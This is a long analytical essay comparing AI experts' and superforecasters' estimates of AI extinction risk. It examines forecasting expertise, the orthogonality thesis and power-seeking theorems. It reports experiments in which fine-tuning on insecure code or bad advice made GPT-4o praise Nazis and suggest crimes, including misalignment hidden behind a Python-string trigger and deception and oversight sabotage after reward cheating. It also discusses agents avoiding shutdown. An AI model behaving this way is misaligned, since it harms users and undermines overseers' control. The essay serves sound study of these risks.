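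A few safety researchers may account for much of the correlation. They made up about 9% of the sample, and their average answers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered the questions about beliefs. On the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, they averaged 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If they also scored about two points higher than everyone else on familiarity with instrumental convergence, those seven could account for more than half of the correlation, by a rough calculation. Many of them had come through a safety fellowship, and people usually apply for one because they already take the risk seriously.

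Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents rated the same statements before and after reading one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, we might expect reading to have had a larger effect, but the experiment could easily have missed a real change. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so each passage had roughly 20 readers. The reading also took less than five minutes, which is too little time to acquire expertise in alignment. A better test would compare machine learning researchers' risk estimates before and after a compulsory alignment course with those of similar researchers who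 took a different course. The course would need to be compulsory so that researchers didn't choose it out of concern about AI risk.

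## The view that nobody has shown expertise on this question

On a third view, the lack of feedback on forecasts of human extinction matters more than anything AI experts or superforecasters know. People become reliable judges by making many judgments and finding out which were wrong. Neither group has been able to do this with extinction, because as long as people survive, a forecast of 3% and one of 0.38% look about equally good. Both numbers may therefore be guesses, in which case we would have no reason to defer to either group.

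### When experience produces skill

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They expected to disagree. Klein had studied fire commanders who could notice signs that a house was about to collapse. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He remained sure he could tell who would do well even after the training school's results showed his assessments to be almost worthless.

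They eventually agreed on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what happens next. People also need a chance to learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Both conditions hold for experienced nurses who can tell that a newborn has a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back. Stock pickers lack valid cues, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would predict it. Confidence is a poor guide to skill, since unskilled people can feel as sure as skilled ones.

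Nobody has had feedback on their judgments about extinction from AI, and nobody knows whether the subject is regular enough for feedback to help. AI researchers do get quick feedback on other things, and may learn within a day whether a change to a model's training improved its performance. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at some of a profession's tasks but not others, and think it is normal. Auditors, for example, can be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. The danger is that professionals carry confidence over from one task to another, and neither they nor the people watching them can easily tell where the skill ends. A person could be excellent at predicting whether a model will learn to write software but poor at predicting whether it would try to seize power.

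Superforecasters have had more practice at turning evidence into probabilities, and more feedback on their accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines them as people who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a site for geopolitical forecasts. But Hadshar, who analysed the XPT's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, sees only limited evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects, distant dates or events unlike those of the past.

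The evidence on experts' long-term forecasts is discouraging. Before his work on superforecasters, Philip Tetlock collected such forecasts from experienced, highly educated experts on politics and economics. On political events, they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this more to the subject than to the experts. They argue that the 20th century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can say how. Whether governments would contain a dangerous AI system in 2070 looks similarly hard to predict. How a training method affects behaviour is a more promising subject for expertise, because researchers can train many systems and watch what they do.

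Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, though, and people who estimate AI risk write out their reasons at length. Readers can check those reasons for invalid steps without waiting to see what happens, as a mathematician checks a new proof. But no rule determines whether the reasons support an estimate of 3% or 0.38%. Carlsmith thought that much of his disagreement with superforecasters was over how much weight to give each consideration, and people mostly choose those weights by intuition.

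### Philosophers and thought experiments

Perhaps years of careful reasoning can replace feedback. Professional philosophers are a good test because they work with thought experiments whose answers nobody can check. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

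In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and another has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read the same options worded in terms of deaths. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths, and 32% did when it was about lives saved. Among the other participants, the figures were 83% and 43%.

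The order of the questions also affected participants' answers. Participants judged whether to save five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it towards one person, and whether to save them by pushing or dropping one person into its path. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two acts as morally equal when they saw the diversion first, and 56% did when they saw it second. Asking participants to reflect, and making them wait 15 seconds, didn't reduce the effect.

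In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann later tested five kinds of wording effect on moral philosophers and laypeople. The philosophers seemed to resist one that misled laypeople, but that advantage may not be statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini (2015) objects that philosophers already know the famous cases, so they aren't doing the same task as everyone else. This weakens the comparison between the groups but doesn't explain why philosophers' answers should depend on the order of the questions.

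Judging a moral dilemma is different from forecasting. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite research in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence better than comparison groups did. Philosophers may therefore be good at finding a gap in an argument, but no better than other people at deciding how much the argument should worry them. Wording changed the public's estimates of extinction risk enormously, and training may not protect experts or superforecasters from this effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite another experiment in which intelligence analysts were more susceptible than college students to the wording of the disease scenario.

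Studying a subject can also change people's judgments without improving them. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One’s Intuitions?* describes philosophy students whose answers to thought experiments changed as they studied, plausibly because they adopted the answers their teachers treated as standard. People who read the AI risk literature could change their estimates in the same way.

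### The only record so far

The only direct comparison of the two groups comes from the 38 XPT questions that the Forecasting Research Institute scored in 2025. Four of them were about AI benchmarks, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
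| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The median superforecaster expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The experts' forecast was closer, which is some evidence that they understood AI progress better. But the four results aren't independent tests, because rapid progress in language models contributed to all of them.

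The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters forecast $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts may simply tend to expect technology to advance quickly, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

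Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, so they have some forecasting skill. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules tend to predict well. The no-change rule always gives extinction a probability of zero, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to record the error.

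Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to estimates of the long-run risks, but participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower risks. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts. But that top fifth was only five people, and skill at predicting colleagues' forecasts is different from knowledge of AI. Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better than experts on this measure because they were better at predicting one another, which may only mean that they belong to a small community and talk a lot.

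More of the questions will have answers in 2030. For one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.

### Agreement about when AGI will arrive

The two groups' expectations about AI have since moved much closer together. In its June 2026 update, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both the median expert and the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

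Over the previous nine months, superforecasters' average forecast of AI's technological importance in 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters may have raised their forecast more in response to feedback, since they had underestimated AI progress by more than the experts had.

Agreement doesn't make either group right. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that there are no true experts on when AGI will arrive, only groups with different weaknesses. The panel's experts include economists and policy specialists as well as AI scientists, and they are a different sample from the XPT's 29.

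Still, the near-agreement suggests that timing can't explain much of any remaining gap in risk estimates. An older result supports this. After the XPT, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Even then, the experts' median was six times the superforecasters'. The groups disagree about what AGI would do once it existed, and nobody has had feedback on predictions about that.

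### Whether to give a number at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton think governments should ignore these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, or by calculating it from a theory. For asteroids, scientists can do some of both, extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones. There are no past events similar to extinction from AI, and no theory for calculating its probability. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the XPT ran from 0.25% to 12%, so the experts didn't share a method that gave similar answers.

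That leaves the forecaster's track record, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic record could reveal a tendency to exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%. The two differ on only about 1% of events, and by very little on each, so luck on all the other events hides the difference. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way of grading probabilities, the number of forecasts needed to show which forecaster is better is roughly:

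forecasts needed ≈ 1 ÷ (lowest probability given)⁴ = 1 ÷ 0.01⁴ = 100 million

But the number is so large because nearly all the events are ordinary. A test of only rare events would be far shorter. Suppose someone gives a 3% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is 0.38%. They should expect about nine to happen, but only about one will. Researchers could therefore detect an eightfold exaggeration, although they would still have to ask whether skill at judging rare floods or coups carries over to AI.

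Narayanan and Kapoor add that if anyone's estimate deserves weight, it is the superforecasters', because earlier research found that trained forecasters outperform subject experts. Superforecasters showed no such advantage in the 2025 scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor also list reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, but deliberately leave out reasons why they might underestimate it. They think people who want to restrict AI bear the burden of proof, but that is a view about policy and gives no reason to think the risk is low. One reader replied that if no estimate is reliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either.

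In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) objects to relying on a single probability because it mixes randomness with ignorance. If only three sides of a die are visible, one with a star and two blank, then between one and four of its six sides have a star. Someone who extrapolates from the visible sides would put the chance of rolling a star at one in three, without revealing that half the die is unknown.

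Lohn would split a forecaster's view into evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. The probability is then the evidence for, divided by the evidence for and against combined. These invented figures would reproduce the XPT medians:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert | 0.3% | 9.7% | 90% | 3% |
| Superforecaster | 0.3% | 78.7% | 21% | 0.38% |

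Here the two people see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about how much evidence there is against one. The XPT didn't ask participants to separate the evidence for from the evidence against, so we can't tell whether they disagreed in this way. Lohn admits that people may be no better at estimating these shares than probabilities, and recommends that officials ask about the evidence on each side as well as the probability.

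People who refuse to estimate a risk still have to decide what to do about it. Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves rely on an unstated estimate when they advise against restricting AI. Her example of a useful number is the Metaculus forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. It stood at 34% in mid-December 2021, when *Foreign Policy* thought an invasion unlikely, and reached 70% about two weeks before the invasion. But those forecasters had new evidence every week and an answer within three months. An estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 can still make someone's view clear, but people can't come to trust it in that way.

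Some decisions don't depend on which group is right. Hadshar reports that when the XPT's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce extinction risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. But halting AI development would cost vastly more, and someone who would accept that cost if the risk were 3% might reject it if the risk were 0.38%.

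## Orthogonality: from what is possible to what training produces

People use the orthogonality thesis to make three different claims:

- Possibility: a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal.
- Independence: intelligence does not by itself push an agent towards good goals.
- Likelihood: the AI systems that companies are now training, or their successors, will probably end up with bad goals.

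The possibility and independence claims are philosophical, and people could debate them without knowing anything about computers. But a dangerous machine that nobody is likely to build doesn't threaten anyone, so the case for AI risk needs the likelihood claim.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued mainly that a superintelligent agent could have almost any goal. One of his examples was an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He noted that giving such an agent a particular goal might not be easy in practice, but he thought a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build in than human-like values. That is much less obvious now that companies build AI by training it on human writing.

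The word "orthogonal" makes the claims easy to confuse because many people take it to mean "uncorrelated", according to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. As with Garfinkel's aeroplane windows, developers don't choose at random, but on that reading AI would seem almost certain to be hostile, since humanity could survive very few of the possible goals. The essayist polled readers on what the thesis implies, and 14 of 16 chose little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose options about what is theoretically possible. The samples were tiny, but they suggest that people who use the term don't agree on what it means.

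Even if intelligence doesn't improve an agent's goals, intelligent systems could still tend to have good ones. Expensive cars usually have good brakes because their makers install them, even though a high price doesn't itself make brakes work. Similarly, nearly everyone able to build a superintelligent system would want it to leave humanity alive.

### Would a superintelligence see what is right?

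Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. They could object to the independence claim by saying that a superintelligence would discover moral truths, as it would mathematical ones, and act on them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell expects something similar, though she doesn't appeal to moral realism. In a 2024 interview quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), she said she didn't believe that a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values".

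In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström sets out what the realist needs: there must be moral facts, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and knowing them must compel the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. The true morality would also have to favour human survival. If pleasure were the only good, for example, a superintelligence might replace us with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

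Bostrom instead replies that even if anyone who fully understands the moral facts is moved by them, a machine could be superb at prediction and planning without the faculty needed for that understanding. It could predict people well without grasping morality, because it would only need to know what they believe is wrong.

Häggström is sceptical of the realist's objection but thinks it should lower our estimate of the risk somewhat. To explain the gap between AI experts and superforecasters by itself, the objection would have to lower the estimate from 3% to 0.38%. Someone would have to be about 87% sure that a superintelligence would discover the true morality, obey it and therefore spare us. That requires a lot of confidence in several disputed philosophical positions at once, so the objection probably explains little of the gap.

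### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two different senses. People who predict that a superintelligent AI would escape human control mean general intelligence, the full range of human abilities at a higher level. When they say that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving a given goal. But humans can reflect on their goals and change them, so an AI with general intelligence should be able to do so too, and might give up a foolish or cruel goal.

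Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. In the risk scenario, this system can work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it never concludes that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this arbitrary, and ask why a system that can think beyond the board to its power supply can't also question whether winning is worth it.

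Häggström answers that the system can question this, but would have to judge the answer by the standards it already has, under which killing everyone is bad only if it leaves the system with fewer games of Go. Likewise, an AI that wanted only to make paperclips could consider switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. It would ask which choice led to more paperclips, and would normally keep its old goal. It might switch if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did. Häggström admits that his reasoning is a little circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal, which the moral realist denies.

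Bales and colleagues reply more simply that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without ever rethinking their goals, and those people had general intelligence. They also point out that the case for AI risk doesn't need a single notion of general intelligence. An AI system would be dangerous if it were good enough at tasks that help in gaining power, such as spreading misinformation or developing weapons. This is probably the best answer to the charge of ambiguity, because it describes the danger without using the disputed word "intelligence". Müller and Cannon themselves accept that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage.

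A reader can follow this whole exchange without knowing any machine learning, but won't learn from it which goals real systems will have. Bales and colleagues note that developers' intentions, the training material and the training method will all constrain those goals. They think both proponents and critics of the arguments for AI risk should pay more attention to the goals systems are likely to have.

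### Learning values from human writing

Today's leading AI systems begin as language models, which learn to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing. Some people argue that they absorb human values in the process.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile. If an AI's goals left out our dislike of boredom, for example, its ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) replied by comparing learning values to learning faces. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but an AI trained on many pictures of faces almost never does. An AI that learned values from examples might get them slightly wrong, but people's values differ slightly too, and we don't usually regard that as a catastrophe. Grace made an exception for a system that only pretends to have the intended values. Training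 might produce one by accident, and its real values could be almost anything.

Thorstad adds that any current language model could explain why the simple game-playing agent was making a mistake when it collected keys and ignored the chests they open. But a system that can explain a value doesn't necessarily act on it. The moral realist faced the same gap between knowing what is right and being moved by it, but with language models, researchers can study the gap by experiment.

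In a more ambitious argument, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen traces values to living things' need to stay alive (*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, 2026). Natural selection gave animals internal checks that steer them away from danger, such as a bitter taste that makes them spit out a poisonous berry. AI systems didn't evolve under that pressure, so Heylighen thinks they have no drive of their own to survive or dominate, and instead have preferences learned from human text.

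Heylighen then argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because intelligence can't work without values. A 500-word answer using a 10,000-word vocabulary could take 10<sup>2000</sup> forms, far too many to examine one by one, so an intelligent system needs a sense of what is relevant. Language models get theirs by learning which words plausibly come next in human writing, where knowledge and values are mixed together. He says a language model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible would never suggest using human flesh, because nothing in ordinary writing makes that a plausible next step.

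A general reader can find a gap in this argument. Even if intelligence needs values to pick out what is relevant, those values needn't be good. A skilled fraudster knows which facts about a victim are relevant. Heylighen also thinks that the texts models learn from are very unlikely to contain criminal plans, but crime novels and court reports contain many. His argument gives some reason to expect decent behaviour by default, but it doesn't show how easily further training could change that behaviour.

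### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of further training could greatly change a model's behaviour. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that already had safety training, on 6,000 examples, each pairing a request for programming help with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

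Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Incorrect answers in any of the subjects made the model broadly misaligned, while correct ones didn't. When someone who needed money quickly asked for ideas, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. The effect also appears in small models such as OLMo 3 7B. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), more than 95% of its answers were aligned before it was trained on bad advice, and more than 40% were misaligned afterwards.

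Wang and colleagues then searched GPT-4o for a cause, using a tool that splits a network's activity into parts that people can try to interpret. They associated one part with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. On this explanation, the model had learned from human writing how both villains and decent people talk, and the bad advice made it act more like the villains. If so, language models absorb human values along with knowledge, as Heylighen says, but those include bad values as well as good ones.

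Another possibility is that fine-tuning makes a model forget its earlier safety training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. A popular chemistry answer doesn't seem villainous, so this result fits forgetting better. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with no safety training to forget became about as misaligned as the ordinary one.

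### What a reader without machine learning knowledge would miss

Wang and colleagues also reported that after they fine-tuned a model on insecure code, training it on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the resulting misalignment completely. A general reader could reasonably conclude that the problem was minor.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that such a remedy can hide the problem. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. They then asked the models general questions, sometimes normally and sometimes with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the code in the training data.

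| Model and share of insecure code in its training | Misaligned answers, asked normally | Misaligned answers, asked for a Python string |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Models trained on insecure code could still be misaligned in this way after further training on 10,000 harmless examples. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

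Anyone can understand these results, but thinking to ask for a Python string takes some experience with language models. A reader without that experience would probably take good answers to ordinary questions as evidence of good values. Harry Collins's question about power recycling at LIGO required the same kind of knowledge.

Specialists can miss such things too. Betley and colleagues found no emergent misalignment when the training requests said the insecure code was for educational purposes, which suggested that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with GPT-4.1 and did find misalignment once their test questions included cues from the training requests. Wang and colleagues call emergent misalignment "surprising", so specialists' advantage here seems to come more from running experiments than from predicting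 their results.

A general reader would also find it hard to tell how closely the experiments resemble ordinary training. Betley and colleagues used only bad examples, whereas a company's training data would contain far more good ones. When Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment. To decide which result is the better guide to future systems, a reader would need to know how companies train their models.

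Other limits are easier to see. The percentages don't describe ordinary conversations, because researchers chose many of the questions to draw out bad answers. Wang and colleagues counted malicious, illegal and unethical suggestions as misaligned, but not a mere wish for more power, which matters most to the case for AI risk. Suggesting a bank robbery when someone asks for ideas also doesn't show that a model has a lasting goal of its own. The experiments are good evidence that learning from human writing doesn't guarantee good values, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training will produce bad ones.

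A generalist can therefore judge the possibility claim unaided, and should probably accept it. The independence claim is harder to judge, but the difficulty lies in moral philosophy, so a machine learning researcher is no better placed to judge it than a superforecaster. A generalist can reject bad arguments for and against the likelihood claim, but can't judge how likely bad goals are without help from people who know how companies train AI systems.

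## Instrumental convergence: what the power-seeking theorems prove

An AI system with bad goals would endanger humanity only if it also gained a lot of power, and instrumental convergence is the usual reason for expecting it to try. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that agents would find power useful from the claim that they would pursue it. He points out that the case for AI risk needs a much stronger claim than either, which is that many intelligent agents would pursue so much power that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded.

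Nearly everyone pursues money, which is a form of power, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks people don't try partly because they would fail and partly because most find world domination unappealing.

Bad goals alone don't establish this stronger claim. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but that wouldn't lead it to overthrow governments. The argument works only if the agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or wants something else so much that the harm hardly matters to it. Similarly, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that a power-seeking state doesn't necessarily obliterate its competitors, because it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

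Comparisons with people and countries may not hold for machines, so several researchers have tried to prove something about power-seeking mathematically.

### A model of an agent's choices

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved the best-known theorems, which they published in final form in 2021. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making with five parts:

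- a finite set of states the agent could be in
- the actions it can take in each state
- the probability that each action leads to each new state
- a reward for being in each state
- a discount rate, γ (gamma), which sets how much the agent cares about later rewards

If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value and a reward ten steps away for about 35%. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

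A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total discounted reward. Turner and colleagues studied agents that follow optimal policies and so never make mistakes.

They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state s is:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy would earn starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step, which stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The formula also averages over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by their probability.

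For example, suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because that state's reward averages 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With three states to choose from, it has a power of 3/4. An action counts as power-seeking, in this sense, if it leads to states with more power than the alternative does.

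### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues proved that keeping options open is optimal for "most" reward functions. There are infinitely many reward functions, so they had to define "most". They take any reward function, consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states, and count how many reassignments favour each action. "Most" means that the action with more options is favoured at least as often as the other, whichever reward function they start with. The counts can be equal, so the guarantee is only "at least half", which is weaker than many readers would assume.

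In a simple example, a patient agent can either shut down for good or go through a door into a room, where it can settle in place A or place B. Because the agent is patient, only the reward for where it ends up matters. The rewards for shutdown, A and B are 1, 2 and 3, in some order.

| Shutdown | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Go through the door |
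| 1 | 3 | 2 | Go through the door |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Go through the door |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Go through the door |

Shutting down is best in two of the six orders, and going through the door is best in the other four. The proof works by swapping rewards. If shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with A's makes the door the better choice. Each order in which shutdown is best can therefore be paired with a different order in which the door is best, so shutdown can't be best in more than half of them. Here the door is best in twice as many orders because swapping with B works as well. The agent also has more power behind the door. Averaged over the six orders, it gets about 2.67 by choosing the better of A and B, and 2 by shutting down.

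Shutdown would be best in a quarter of the orders with three places behind the door, and in one in a hundred with 99 places. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) confirmed that the tendency can get stronger as the number of similar alternatives grows. It suggests that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man, the video game character, to die immediately, because dying leads to a single "game over" state while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open.

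The result isn't true just by definition. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where a longer road leads to three destinations and a shorter road leads to two of them. The longer road gives the agent more power, but with random rewards the shorter one is optimal two thirds of the time.

Turner and colleagues wrote that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They noted that real tasks often hide information from the agent and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They added that some reassignments may be more likely than others in practice, because designers usually try to specify a good reward.

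### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad calls one objection "premise shifting". The theorems suggest that agents will avoid shutdown, which helps answer anyone who says we could switch off a dangerous AI. But that answer matters only once an AI is already trying to disempower humanity, and the theorems don't show that one would try. An agent could also want power, as Turner and colleagues define it, in order to save the whales. They conjectured, but didn't prove, that patient agents tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

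Thorstad's "threat durability" objection is that developers might easily remove the threat. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move between any two states, but it can only do something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal.

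We can test this by adding six Dreamland states to the shutdown state, A and B from the example above. If all nine states have different rewards, a Dreamland state has the highest reward in two thirds of the possible orders. The reasoning that made shutdown look unlikely would then imply that most agents choose to stay in Dreamland forever.

If that is right, developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If it is wrong, it's probably because an intelligent agent would see that six ways of counting sheep are much the same and would value them similarly. But then we can't infer much about what an agent will choose from the number of states, including the fact that shutdown is only one. Someone drawing the model could have divided shutdown into a hundred states or drawn Dreamland as one.

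A defender can reply that nobody assigns real rewards at random. People usually reward a system for doing more of something, such as answering customers' questions, and it can't earn more rewards once it is switched off or while it isn't doing that task. This is a better argument for expecting resistance to shutdown, but it depends on what people train systems to do and what goals those systems learn, not on the count of reassignments.

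Thorstad's remaining objection is the "motivational inertness" of these reassignments. An agent acts on the values it has, even if most reassignments of them would favour something else. For example, Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, so many reassignments of his values would lead him to commit a crime, but adding to the list of possible crimes doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

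The count would matter if training could easily have given the agent any of the rearranged values. The model doesn't include training, so it can't be used to check whether this is true. Garfinkel's example of aeroplane windows illustrates the same gap without any mathematics.

### From perfect agents to trained ones

Turner and Tadepalli tried to bring the theorems closer to real systems. They accepted that trained agents needn't be even roughly optimal, and extended the result to many "retargetable" decision-makers, meaning systems whose choices change when someone changes a setting such as their goal. This removes the assumption of optimality, but the conclusion is still about most settings of the goal, and we can't infer from it which setting a particular system will have.

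Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar addressed training directly in 2023. They considered a trained agent that faces a new situation in which it could shut down. They assumed the agent was equally likely to have learned any of the goals that fitted its training. Since most of those goals favour staying on, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the assumption of equal likelihood. Suppose you come across somebody's unattended pet albino snake. You have never faced this situation, but you have learned not to steal, so you leave it alone. On Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, an AI that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be no more likely to leave the albino snake alone than to take it. Thorstad cites research showing that current models apply what they have learned to new cases much better than that. His objection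 therefore depends on evidence about how training generalises, as do other counting arguments about trained networks.

Turner later developed a more basic reservation. Another AI safety researcher had objected that finding the optimal policy in anything like the real world would take infinite computing power, so theorems about optimal policies could mislead us about real systems. For example, we know almost nothing about perfect play in the video game StarCraft, but we can be confident that the StarCraft-playing AI AlphaStar won't take over the world. The researcher added that a new network trained on a random reward function would probably get stuck at mediocre behaviour and never develop large-scale goals.

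Turner at first defended the assumption of optimal agents as a simplification that later work could make more realistic. He later wrote that the critic had been right and that ignoring the point had been a serious error. He still thinks the theorems show something interesting about systems that plan using internally represented goals, but he no longer thinks they should be about optimal policies for a reward function.

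### Random desires

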